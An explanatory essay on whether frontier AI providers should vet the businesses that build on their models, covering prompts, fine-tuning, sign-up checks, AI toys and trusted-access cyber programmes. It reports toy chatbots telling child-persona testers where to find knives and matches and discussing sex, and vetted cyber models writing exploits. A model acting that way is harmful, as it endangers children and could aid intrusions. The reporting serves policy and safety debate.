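# Should frontier AI providers vet the businesses that customise their models?

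## Providers, deployers and what customising a model means

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system near the limit of what current technology can do. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models. These providers run their own apps and also sell access to other businesses, called deployers, which customise a model for some purpose and offer the result under their own names. Anthropic calls a deployer an operator, and OpenAI calls it a developer. Vetting means any check on a deployer before it gets access. Providers already do some vetting, but people disagree about how much more they should do and whether a regulator should do it instead, much as regulators decide who may run a television channel or a bank.

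Bramble Toys, an invented firm, wants to sell a talking bear for five-year-olds. The bear contains a microphone, a speaker and a wifi chip, but no AI model. When a child speaks, the bear sends the sound to Bramble's server, which turns it into text and adds Bramble's own instructions. The server then sends everything to an AI provider's model through an API, the interface by which one company's software calls another's. The model's reply travels back the same way, and the bear reads it aloud.

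Bramble can buy access from the provider or from a reseller, a company that sells its own customers access to the provider's model. The largest resellers are cloud companies. Microsoft sells Anthropic's model, Claude, alongside models from OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek. Google sells Claude and xAI's Grok alongside its own Gemini, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. AWS, Amazon's cloud arm, lists the Claude 5 family among hundreds of other models in *Models at a glance*. There are also unofficial resellers, which Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars. The policy specifically mentions services that route other people's requests through consumer subscriptions.

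Each party sees a different part of the arrangement. A provider that sells directly to Bramble holds its account details and receives every request, including Bramble's instructions and the child's words. It does not see the bear, the box or the advertising. If a cloud company sits in between, the cloud company has the account, and the provider may never have heard of Bramble. The provider may not see the training data either. In *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025), AWS promises customers that their data never leaves its environment while they customise a model. At launch that service covered only one of Amazon's own models, but the same promise for another company's model would keep the data from that model's maker. Parents see the least. Anthropic requires a consumer chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, at the start of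 each session or in the product's interface, but the deployer does not have to name Anthropic or Claude.

Anthropic's rules nonetheless apply to businesses on its API, customers of clouds and authorised resellers, and end users. They do not exclude any industry as such. A toy maker may use Claude if it follows the general rules and extra guidelines for products that serve minors. So Bramble has obligations to Anthropic even if nobody at Anthropic has ever looked at the company.

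### What a system prompt can change

The instructions that Bramble's server adds are called the system prompt, which the model receives before anything the user says. A deployer writes it in ordinary language. Bramble's might be a page long and say that the bear's name is Moss, that it speaks in short sentences, that it never asks where the child lives, and that it changes the subject if the child brings up knives. The system prompt doesn't change the model itself. Bramble's software sends the text again with each request, and a second later the same model may be answering for a law firm under different instructions.

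Real system prompts consist mostly of routine instructions. Lawfare quotes a line from Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 that tells the model to leave out bullet points and bold type when a person asks it to. OpenAI suggests that developers tell GPT-6 Astra to "bias towards action" if they want it to work more independently.

A prompt can change only some of a model's behaviour, because providers train their models to rank instructions by who gave them. OpenAI divides its own rules into a small set that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults that developers or users can change. A user who asks for a mocking roast will generally get one, since the policy against abuse is only a default, but a hard rule forbids helping with a bomb. Anthropic has a similar arrangement. According to a clause copied by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, deployers can loosen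 some of Claude's defaults as well as tighten them, so two products built on one model may treat the same question differently. Bramble could make Moss rude, but it should not be able to make Moss explain explosives. The hard rules can still fail, because they are trained habits and people sometimes talk models out of them.

### How fine-tuning reaches deeper

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Fine-tuning changes those weights by training the model further on the deployer's own examples. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* includes a sample file for a chatbot called Clippy. Each line contains a question, the answer the deployer wants, and a system prompt describing Clippy as factual but sarcastic. When asked for the largest planet, for example, Clippy should name Jupiter and add "you might have heard of it...or not". The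 training software calculates how likely the model was to give that answer and adjusts the weights to make it more likely. After enough examples, the model also answers sarcastically when asked questions that weren't in the file.

This takes little effort. The deployer uploads a file, picks a base model and starts the job, which runs for minutes or hours. Microsoft requires at least ten examples, suggests starting with 50 and prefers hundreds or thousands. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* advises 100 to 500. In one variant, preference tuning, the deployer supplies pairs of better and worse answers. In another, reinforcement fine-tuning, the model generates several answers, a scoring program grades them, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. Google Cloud says a few dozen prompts are often enough for this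 method.

Fine-tuning doesn't have to change every weight. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Suppose one of the model's tables of weights, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA might train two smaller tables, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then computes with W + BA instead of W. Together, B and A hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W.

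This matters for safety because the provider's hard rules are also in the weights. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) describes how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training and later published a full version, more than ten times as long as the model's published system prompt. A deployer's prompt adds instructions on top of such training, but fine-tuning can overwrite some of that training, occasionally by accident.

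Fine-tuning also makes a deployer harder to check. A reviewer can read Bramble's page of instructions in five minutes, but can't tell what the bear will do by reading 131,072 altered numbers. The reviewer can look through the training examples, but someone has to test the tuned model to find out how it behaves. Microsoft does some of this testing. When a customer pauses a training job, Microsoft runs safety evaluations before it releases the half-trained model for use.

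### Fine-tuning is becoming rarer

Fine-tuning was once a standard product. OpenAI reported in April 2024 that thousands of organisations had used its service to train hundreds of thousands of models since August 2023. The company is now closing that service. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, and on 2 July it cut off those that had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days. On 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from all organisations. Existing tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. It will retire the main versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027.

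OpenAI gave a commercial reason. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes its email to developers, which explained that newer models follow instructions much better and that prompting is now cheaper and faster. Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells tools for the work that replaces fine-tuning, so his article has an interest in the trend it describes. But the other large sellers' own documentation mostly points the same way:

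- **Microsoft** still lets existing customers tune GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, until at least April 2027, and Microsoft will host the results until that October. These are all models from 2024 and 2025. For GPT-5, Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes access by invitation only.
- **Amazon** offers tuning for its own Nova and Titan models and for Meta's Llama. From Anthropic, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists a single model, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. Amazon sells the current Claude models but does not list them for tuning.
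- **Google** is the partial exception. It offers all three kinds of tuning for Gemini, and added reinforcement fine-tuning to its web console, as a preview, in September 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists tuning for that model, which came out in May 2026. Flash is Google's cheaper and faster line, though, and not its most capable one.

Most customising of the strongest models therefore now happens through prompts, tools and connected data. I infer this from what is on sale, not from a count of deployers, but I doubt it is far wrong, because the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from these lists. Tools are functions that the model may call, such as one that plays a lullaby through the bear's speaker. Connected data are documents that the deployer's software looks up and pastes into the request, such as bedtime stories from Bramble's library. A few specialist firms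 still train heavily, as Laurie Voss of the software company Arize told Sawers. Anybody can also tune an open-weight model, which its maker lets people download and modify.

The change makes deployers' work easier for a provider to read but harder to vet conclusively. The prompt reaches the model as plain text, but Bramble can rewrite it at any time without asking anyone. Bramble's tools run on its own servers, so the provider sees the call and the result but not the code. OpenAI let developers store reusable prompts on its platform, but it set 30 November 2026 as the end date for that feature and told them to move the text into their own applications.

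### A ladder of checks

Before selling Bramble any of this, a seller can ask for very little or a great deal. The table lists the possible checks roughly in order of cost, cheapest first.

| Check | What it reveals | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and card details | Somebody controls an email address and a way to pay | Who that is, whether the card is stolen, how many other accounts they have |
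| Identity | A real, named person opened the account, and the seller can recognise them if it has banned them before | Whom the person works for, and whether they are signing up on behalf of somebody else |
| Registered business and owners | A company exists in law and certain people own it | What the company makes, and whether the owners on paper are the real ones |
| Declared purpose | What the company says it will build, which the seller can compare with its later use | Whether the statement is true, and whether it will still be true in six months |
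| Fitness test | The applicant's record, its finances and the competence of the people in charge | How the product behaves, and a good deal about any new firm, which has no record |
| Licence | Little more about the applicant, but the holder accepts conditions and can lose the permission | Whatever the tests behind the licence did not cover |

A know-your-customer (KYC) check is the procedure that banks must follow with their clients. It covers the rows from identity to declared purpose, meaning who the customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. These are matters of fact, at least in principle. A fitness test requires a judgement about whether the applicant is honest, competent and sound enough to be in the business at all, and two careful examiners could disagree about Bramble. A licence is permission that a firm needs before it acts. It carries conditions, and the issuer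 can withdraw it. A state can require a licence of every firm in the trade, while a provider can impose something close to one by contract, but only on its own customers.

Companies already use different checks for different products. In *Allowlist request*, a June 2026 post on a Google developer forum, Dev_Team1 asked for permission to tune a newer Gemini model. The team gave a project name, confirmed that its billing was active and said in one sentence that the purpose was real-time interviews. The reply sent the team to its sales representative. Anthropic runs verification programmes for customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences who want some of Claude's safeguards relaxed. These are examples of trusted access, in which a provider gives vetted customers capabilities that it withholds from everyone else.

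### Whether, who and what

Arguments about vetting often run three questions together, and a person can answer each without settling the others.

One question is whether to vet at all. The alternative is monitoring, watching how deployers use the model once admitted and acting on violations. Anthropic does this for all its customers, and can warn, slow down, suspend or expel them. Vetting is worthwhile only if it stops something that monitoring would miss or catch too late. With a toy, that could be after a child has been hurt. Vetting also makes every honest toy maker wait for approval.

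The provider, a reseller or a government could do the vetting. The provider can read the traffic, at least when it sells directly, but it also earns money from the sale. A reseller knows the customer better but may know the model less well. A government can compel a firm to produce documents and can apply one rule to every provider, so a deployer refused by one could not simply go to another. Combinations are also possible. Since September 2026, for example, Google Cloud has offered Anthropic's cybersecurity programme to its own customers.

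The last is whether to judge the applicant or the product. Judging the applicant means looking into Bramble's owners, accounts and past conduct, while judging the product means talking to the bear the way a five-year-old would. The results can differ, because a firm's reputation doesn't determine whether its bear will discuss matches with a child. A product test also goes out of date quickly. Bramble may edit its prompt the day after the bear passes, and even if Bramble changes nothing, the provider will eventually retire the underlying model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring its generally available models, barring safety or compliance concerns, so a bear that passed its test in January could be running on a different model by Christmas.

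## The case for open sign-up and policing conduct afterwards

Open sign-up is already close to normal practice. A business can usually start building on a frontier model within minutes of giving an email address and a card number, and the provider intervenes later if the business breaks the rules. The argument for keeping this system is that a provider learns more from a week of a business's traffic than from any form the business could fill in.

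One argument for open sign-up is that vetting would mostly turn away harmless businesses if harmful ones are rare. Suppose that 100,000 businesses sign up in a year, and that 100 of them will go on to do serious harm. A very good questionnaire might catch 80 of those 100 and wrongly flag only 2% of the rest. The provider would then turn away 2,078 businesses, of which 1,998, or 96%, would have done no harm. If harmful firms made up a tenth of applicants, about four in five of the businesses flagged by the same questionnaire would be harmful. Harmful firms are plausibly rare among API customers in general, who build things like invoice readers and help desks. This is less obvious for makers of AI toys, since Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media for families, judged 27% of the toys' outputs inappropriate for children.

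A stranger's intentions are also hard to judge, because the firms with the most to hide have the most reason to give a good answer. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that child-safety groups found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site, and that many listings promoted a toy for children as young as three while giving its age range as 16 to 18. A seller that tells Amazon its toy is for 16- to 18-year-olds would presumably tell OpenAI the same. Other firms have no bad intentions to detect but are careless without yet knowing it. Their carelessness can show in their traffic, at least when the provider sells to them directly.

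### What the deployer knows

The provider may also be less competent to judge than the business deploying the model. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) considers who should have the last word when an AI system takes a consequential action inside an organisation. The provider has a claim because it knows the model's abilities and failings best and sees new dangers earliest. Wang nevertheless prefers the deployer, because a provider may know nothing about the local regulations, the contracts involved, the other party to a deal, or how much harm a mistake would do. A provider that rules on such matters anyway has what Wang calls "authority without consequence", since somebody else suffers when it is wrong.

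Wang finds support for this in official guidance. The EU puts duties on the providers of powerful models, but Article 26 of its AI Act leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources for human oversight. NIST, the American standards agency, addresses its voluntary framework to any organisation that builds or uses AI, and expects each to apply it according to its own tolerance for risk. Singapore holds organisations accountable for the AI agents they deploy. Wang concedes that the EU places more responsibility on providers than the others do.

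In Bramble's case, the argument is that a toy company knows which safety rules apply where it sells, what it promises on the box and how five-year-olds talk to toy bears. A reviewer at a model company knows little of this, and the next applicant might be from an unrelated industry, such as funeral services.

Wang's reasoning doesn't fully apply to toys, though. It concerns actions such as approving a purchase or changing a company's live software, and a provider could check a firm at sign-up and still leave those decisions to the firm. It also depends on the deployer bearing the consequences. A bank can expect to answer for a bad decision it lets an AI make, but if a toy bear teaches a child to strike matches, the child gets burned, and the seller may be a small company on another continent. Even for enterprises, Wang accepts that providers should keep strong authority over the release of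 frontier capabilities.

### How providers police their customers

Policing starts with a contract, because Bramble has to accept the provider's usage policy to open an account. If that policy also covers the product's users, as Anthropic's does, Bramble has to pass the rules on, normally through its own terms and its system prompt. Some uses carry conditions. For example, Anthropic lets a deployer give people medical, legal or financial advice, but a qualified person has to review each personal recommendation first, and the deployer has to tell the customer that AI produced it.

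Providers disagree about products for children, though OpenAI and Anthropic both allow them. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company's policies forbid any use that would "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old". OpenAI also requires deployers that target children to obtain parental consent and follow the relevant safety and privacy laws, including COPPA, the American law on children's online privacy. Anthropic has extra guidelines for children's products.

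Google's terms rule out any service "directed towards" people under 18 or "likely to be accessed by" them, according to NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a reworded copy of a March 2026 NBC News story. The same story reports that xAI's consumer terms exclude children under 13, but its terms for businesses contain no such exclusion.

Providers monitor use mostly with software. A classifier is a program, often a small AI model, that estimates how likely a request or reply is to break a particular rule. If the estimate is high, the provider can block the reply immediately. If it is moderate, the provider can record it and have a person review the account after several such records. Setting a lower threshold for blocking catches more replies that break the rules but also blocks more acceptable ones, so Anthropic tells customers that a blocked output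 doesn't by itself mean they have broken its policy.

Anthropic can penalise customers it only suspects of a violation. It also forbids them from opening a new account to get round a ban, or giving access to anyone it has banned. Its Usage Policy does not describe an appeal procedure, but a system that punishes after the fact needs a good one, because a suspended deployer may already have staff and customers who depend on the product.

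### The PIRG sign-up test

In early 2026 the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, tested how easily a toymaker could get developer access to AI models. R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich published the results on 2 March as *How AI models not for kids are ending up in toys*. The researchers applied to OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. They used a name that made their purpose clear, "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to da Costa in *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*.

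According to a report quoted in Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked researchers "no substantive vetting questions". They asked only for basic information such as an email address and a card number. Only Anthropic asked how the researchers intended to use its models and whether the product was for minors.

PIRG then used three of the platforms to build a chatbot that imitated a children's AI teddy bear, taking less than 15 minutes each time. NBC News Clone identifies the three as Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Anthropic's question therefore didn't stop PIRG from building the chatbot, though Anthropic permits such products and had no reason to refuse one merely for being a toy. The result is more awkward for Google, which let a customer with "AI Toy" in its name build a prototype that Google's terms would forbid it to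 sell.

Anthropic's form also had a gap. NBC News found that it did not show the supplementary guidelines on minors to developers who signed up as individuals instead of organisations. A one-person toy company could therefore answer truthfully and still miss them.

PIRG also found over 20 toys on sale whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's models and five whose sellers claimed to use Google's. A few sellers named Anthropic or xAI. These claims are weak evidence of which models the toys use, because some sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products and some claimed to use both OpenAI's and Google's systems.

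OpenAI replied that its rules on minors apply to every developer and that it runs classifiers to help enforce them. Anthropic pointed to its usage policy and said developers must use age-appropriate safeguards. Google and xAI did not respond to NBC News.

PIRG thinks AI providers contradict themselves. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI keep children under 13 off their own chatbots, and Anthropic sets the limit at 18, yet all five sell the underlying models to people who may build products for toddlers. *AI chatbots aren't for kids...so why are they in toys?* (Giese, 2026) reposts an email in which PIRG's president, Faye Park, objects that providers "outsource something as important as child safety" to companies they know nothing about.

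An age limit on a general product doesn't imply that every narrower product is unsafe. ChatGPT will discuss almost anything with anyone, while a deployer can confine the same model to bedtime stories. NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex* notes that Anthropic lets children use versions of Claude that deployers have modified with safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the safeguards working. PIRG's tests found that they vary from toy to toy and sometimes break down completely.

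The sign-up test proves less than the headlines suggested. It showed that a toymaker can get access, which OpenAI and Anthropic allow anyway, but not how long a dangerous toy would keep that access. PIRG built prototypes, not products with thousands of users, so a provider that relies on catching bad behaviour in use would have had little to detect.

The test weakens one part of the case for open sign-up. Providers may be unable to detect dishonest applicants, but honest ones will say whether their product is for children if asked, and four of the five companies didn't ask. If Bramble ticks a box marked "for children", the provider can apply stricter classifiers to the bear from the first day. Google could decline the application. Cross told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who has said they intend to make a children's product. Answering the question would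 take honest applicants a few seconds, and the list would make policing afterwards work better.

### FoloToy and Alilo

The dispute began with Kumma, a $99 toy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and was made by FoloToy, a company based in Singapore. In November 2025 PIRG published its annual toy-safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), which covered toys with AI chatbots for the first time. Kumma had told its testers where to find knives, matches and pills, given detailed instructions for lighting a fire, and discussed sexual fetishes at length.

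Within days, OpenAI said it had suspended the developer "for violating our policies," in a statement quoted in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys and announced a safety audit of its whole range, and Gizmodo's *AI Powered Teddy Bear Caught Talking About Sexual Fetishes* found nothing for sale on its website. Kumma was back by 12 December, and PIRG tested it again and reported that it no longer explained matches or kinks, according to Harding. When PIRG repeated its tests in November 2026, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long.

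It is unclear which model does this. FoloToy's chief executive told NBC News in December 2025 that the company now ran partly on GPT-5. According to *AI toys for kids* (2025), a blog that quotes the NBC story, OpenAI replied that FoloToy was still banned. In March 2026 FoloToy was claiming to offer GPT-5.1, and OpenAI again told PIRG that it had revoked the company's access. Landymore suggests that FoloToy's claim may be false, or that the company may have opened an account under another name or be using one of OpenAI's open-weight models. A reseller could also be supplying it. OpenAI has not explained the discrepancy. A ban is a poor deterrent if the banned company can plausibly claim to have evaded it, and bans are hard to enforce without at least verifying who opens an account.

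Alilo, a company in Shenzhen, makes products for children up to age six. It advertised its Smart AI Bunny as using GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. In December 2025 PIRG released a video of the bunny discussing what "kink" means. OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo, had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain, and was investigating whether Alilo was sending traffic through its API. Either the advertising was wrong or Alilo was accessing the model by a route that OpenAI hadn't recognised.

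Alilo said it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". Eleven months later the bunny failed again. It gave PIRG's testers sexually explicit advice and told them where in a house to look for knives, bleach, batteries and plastic bags, Daily Voice reports. PIRG concluded that whatever Alilo had changed was not enough.

### Acting after somebody complains

OpenAI says that it monitors every developer on its API, but it suspended FoloToy only after PIRG, a consumer group, published its findings. OpenAI's classifiers may have missed the problem because they lacked context. Frank talk about sex with an adult doesn't necessarily break a rule about minors, and PIRG's testers were adults. The words are alarming because they come from a teddy bear. A system prompt would often reveal that context, but the classifier has to take it into account, and the provider has to have decided to apply stricter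 rules to such toys.

These cases are also a skewed sample, because nobody would write a news story about OpenAI cutting off a careless toymaker in its first week. Two well-known failures therefore can't establish how often monitoring fails. They do show that monitoring missed or tolerated an obvious problem in a product whose developer OpenAI could identify and suspend. OpenAI's models also seem to be common in this small market. *AI toys are telling kids how to find knives* quotes PIRG's view that at least four of the five toys in the group's December 2025 report relied partly on them.

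Providers can't recognise some misconduct from the data that reaches their servers. PIRG found in 2026 that two toys, Curio's Grok rocket and the Ropet Kamomo, listened to nearby conversations whenever they were switched on. The Ropet also photographed a researcher while it was in "Minor Mode", which its maker says prevents new photos. A model provider that receives a line of text can't tell that the microphone was always on.

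Defenders of open sign-up can fairly reply that most entry checks would have passed both FoloToy and Alilo. Both companies sell real toys under their own names, and Alilo has been in business since 2010. Each could have proved its identity, named its owners and truthfully said that it made toys. PIRG found the problem by talking to the toys, which it could do without any information collected at sign-up. On this view, policing afterwards worked with FoloToy. A public report led to a suspension within days and a better bear within about a month, and the improvement had lasted a year later.

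Alilo's case makes that success look fragile. Both companies got bad publicity, but OpenAI could suspend only FoloToy, and only FoloToy's toy improved. Two companies are too few to prove that the suspension made the difference, and FoloToy may have been more willing to fix its product. But a provider can't penalise a deployer it can't find. Correcting firms one at a time also leaves the next firm free to repeat the mistake. While PIRG was confirming that Kumma had improved, it found that a newcomer, the $120 GoLabs AI Panda, gave testers a ten-point list of places to find knives.

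Regulators and retailers can also police conduct. In March 2026 Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand asked the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, to use its existing powers against toymakers that deceive parents or misuse children's data. They suggested seeking a court order to halt deceptive marketing while a case proceeds (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). On 23 November more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys until independent tests showed they were safe. Amazon initially replied that it requires sellers to obey the law.

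Ten days later, Amazon began removing many of the toys and announced strict product checks for future ones, according to Ulanoff (2026) in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*. LAist's *Amazon unlists most AI chatbot toys over child safety concerns* (2026) reports that it removed most of those on sale. Supporters of open sign-up can point out that a shop is better placed than an API provider to inspect a toy, because it can examine the finished product. But Amazon had been policing these toys after they went on sale, and it decided that this was not enough.

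The case for waiting until something goes wrong depends on how much harm the first failure does. If a badly built invoice reader gets a total wrong, the customer complains and the deployer fixes it, so waiting does little harm. But the first serious failure of an AI toy bear could cause a fire. The case for waiting is therefore strong for most of what deployers build but weak for products that let young children use a model, even if almost all toymakers mean well.

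### A duty to serve

A stronger version would take away the provider's right to refuse customers. Under the old doctrine of common carriage, a railway or telephone company had to serve anyone who paid the standard rate and obeyed its reasonable rules. A similar duty would require Google or OpenAI to sell access to any lawful deployer on published terms. The provider could still cut off a customer, but it would have to show what the customer had done wrong.

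The reason for such a duty is that there are so few providers. Somebody refused by one baker can go to another, but two or three refusals by AI providers could close a line of business that no legislature has banned. If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all copied Google's rule on minors, for example, Bramble would have to fall back on an open-weight model or give up, and four companies would have decided whether children may have talking toys built on the best models. Wang doesn't go this far, but does argue that because frontier AI is concentrated in a few firms, we should be particularly suspicious of theories that give those firms more authority.

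FoloToy's case supports this argument a little. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension. PIRG confirmed in December 2025 that the bear had improved, yet in March 2026 OpenAI still described the company as banned. OpenAI may have had good reasons, including FoloToy's claims to be using its models despite the ban. A duty to serve would have required OpenAI to state its reasons and give FoloToy a way to earn back its access.

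A duty to serve could also settle who is responsible for misuse. A telephone company that must connect every caller has a good excuse when one of them commits fraud, and a provider that couldn't choose its deployers could claim the same.

The comparison fails because a telephone line carries what callers say, while a model composes the reply. When a toy bear explains how to strike a match, the explanation comes from the provider's own product. Parents would reasonably object if the provider were required to supply the model and also excused from responsibility for the result.

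Requiring deployers only to be lawful also sets a low standard where there is little law. In November 2025 PIRG described AI toys as "still practically unregulated" (quoted in Gizmodo). OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking OpenAI's policies, without having to wait for a court to decide whether the bear was illegal. Under a strict duty to serve any lawful deployer, it might have had to keep answering Kumma's requests through the Christmas season. A milder duty would let providers enforce their own reasonable safety rules if they applied them equally and heard appeals. That would protect Bramble from an arbitrary refusal, but somebody would have to decide which rules were reasonable.

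## The case for vetting only where capabilities are dangerous

A provider could also let almost anyone buy ordinary access and vet only the customers who want capabilities that could do great harm. Bramble would sign up with a card and start work, but a firm that wanted a model to write working attacks on computer systems would first have to show who it was and why it needed them.

OpenAI takes roughly this view in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), which argues that broad access to general models can coexist with tighter controls on riskier capabilities. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose the principle that the more capable, autonomous and potentially harmful a system is, the fewer people should have access to it and the more conditions they should meet. They warn against automatically giving everyone each new capability,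 and against restricting harmless systems out of fear of the strongest ones.

The argument is mostly about costs. Let p be the share of applicants who would do serious harm, d the share of those that a check catches, and f the share of honest applicants that it wrongly refuses. Let H be the damage one harmful customer would do before monitoring caught it, L the loss from refusing an honest one, and c the cost of processing an application. Vetting is worthwhile if

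pdH > c + (1 − p)fL

The left side is the damage prevented per applicant, and the right side is the cost of preventing it. In the earlier example of 100,000 businesses, p was 0.001, d was 0.8 and f was 0.02. Suppose an application costs $40 to process and refusing an honest business loses $10,000. A harmful customer would then have to do about $300,000 of damage before vetting broke even. A careless invoice reader probably wouldn't do that much, but somebody who used a model to shut down a hospital's computers easily could.

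Monitoring also works less well for some dangerous capabilities. As OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out, a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from a programmer who wants to fix them or from a thief who has copied somebody else's software. Unless the provider knows something about who is asking, it has to help both or refuse both.

Where a capability is dangerous, providers have mostly chosen to refuse it to honest specialists and attackers alike. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. Vetting therefore gives honest specialists access they would otherwise lack. An applicant who fails keeps the ordinary product, and so loses less than if the provider vetted every customer before granting any access.

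### Checking who the customer is

OpenAI began asking some API customers for identity documents in April 2025. *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (Biometric Update, 2025) reports that a process called Verified Organization gave customers access to advanced models and other features. It required a government-issued ID from a country that OpenAI supported. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which made it harder for one person to open many accounts. OpenAI said it added the check because a small minority of developers deliberately broke its policies. It was already screening new users against international sanctions lists.

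The current process can examine the business more closely. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* separates business verification from identity verification, and a product may require either or both. For business verification, the customer gives its legal name and address, describes its activities or intended use, and supplies official documents. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number and proof that the person applying can act for the organisation. It may then check the answers against official registers and screen the customer for risk. Identity verification requires an original, physical ID and sometimes a selfie. One person can now verify only one account or organisation.

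A refused applicant may never learn why, because OpenAI does not give details of individual decisions. It lets no one manually override them and offers retries or appeals only in some cases. The applicant can keep whatever access it already had. Most of the process is a know-your-customer check, but "risk screening" could include judgements that outsiders can't examine.

OpenAI requires customers to pass verification only for certain products, features, models or programmes, and passing doesn't guarantee access to all of them.

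Anthropic started checking some users' identities in April 2026. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that a privacy policy in force since 8 July covers these checks for Anthropic's consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max), but not for Team, Enterprise or API customers. Users show an ID and take a selfie through Persona, a verification company that OpenAI has also used. Business Today (2026) found users complaining about the checks, including one who wrote, "We are living in 1984." The process reportedly took two minutes.

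Anthropic uses verification for only "a few use cases", such as when a customer wants certain capabilities or when the company is checking the integrity of its platform. For example, a business on the API has to pass verification to join Anthropic's cybersecurity programme. *Identity verification on Claude* describes a separate check for organisations, which covers their legal name, address and registration number, plus the ID and possibly a selfie of the person applying. Customers who run out of attempts can ask Anthropic to look at the problem, and those who are banned can appeal using a form.

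Someone who just chats with Claude may have to show a passport, while a business that builds on Claude for thousands of people usually only has to describe itself and its plans to Anthropic and pay.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026. Individuals who verified their identity ran into fewer blocks on security work, and OpenAI invited a limited set of organisations to use more permissive models. In April it announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model fine-tuned to refuse less.

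OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how approved access changed the models' responses. The company asked for code to exploit a published vulnerability in the web software React. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered a safer alternative, such as a program to check whether a system was affected. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. OpenAI then asked for a test against a live web address. GPT-5.5 refused even with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack tool and used it to break into a test machine.

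On 10 August OpenAI divided the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with fewer safeguards, for jobs such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, including developing exploits and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses).

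OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often its models would carry out requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialised model | 57.3% |
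| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference in this test because it removes the filters around the model, but the model itself still refuses. The test consisted of the kind of work that OpenAI reserves for Red, so the result doesn't show that Blue is useless.

Red seems to remove refusals more than it adds skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into exploits. But it did worse on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to shorter reports, and Sol performed best on a harder exploit test at its standard length. So much of the dangerous ability is already in the general model, behind filters and trained refusals. Vetting Red's customers does little good if an unvetted customer can use prompts to get past Sol's refusals.

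Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security expertise and the work they want to do. OpenAI then considers their identity, the risks, the intended use and their ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval. An individual can apply only for Blue, and must be an adult with a paid plan, a verified identity and a physical security key. OpenAI requires the key because anyone who stole the account could use everything its owner had been cleared to use.

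OpenAI has added restrictions since August. By November, an organisation with Red access needed separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, and Blue access did not reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest general model. OpenAI has also made mistakes in vetting. In August, it withdrew Blue access from some individuals after correcting a fault in its verification system. It apologised and let them reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. At the time, applicants whom Daybreak rejected could not retry or appeal.

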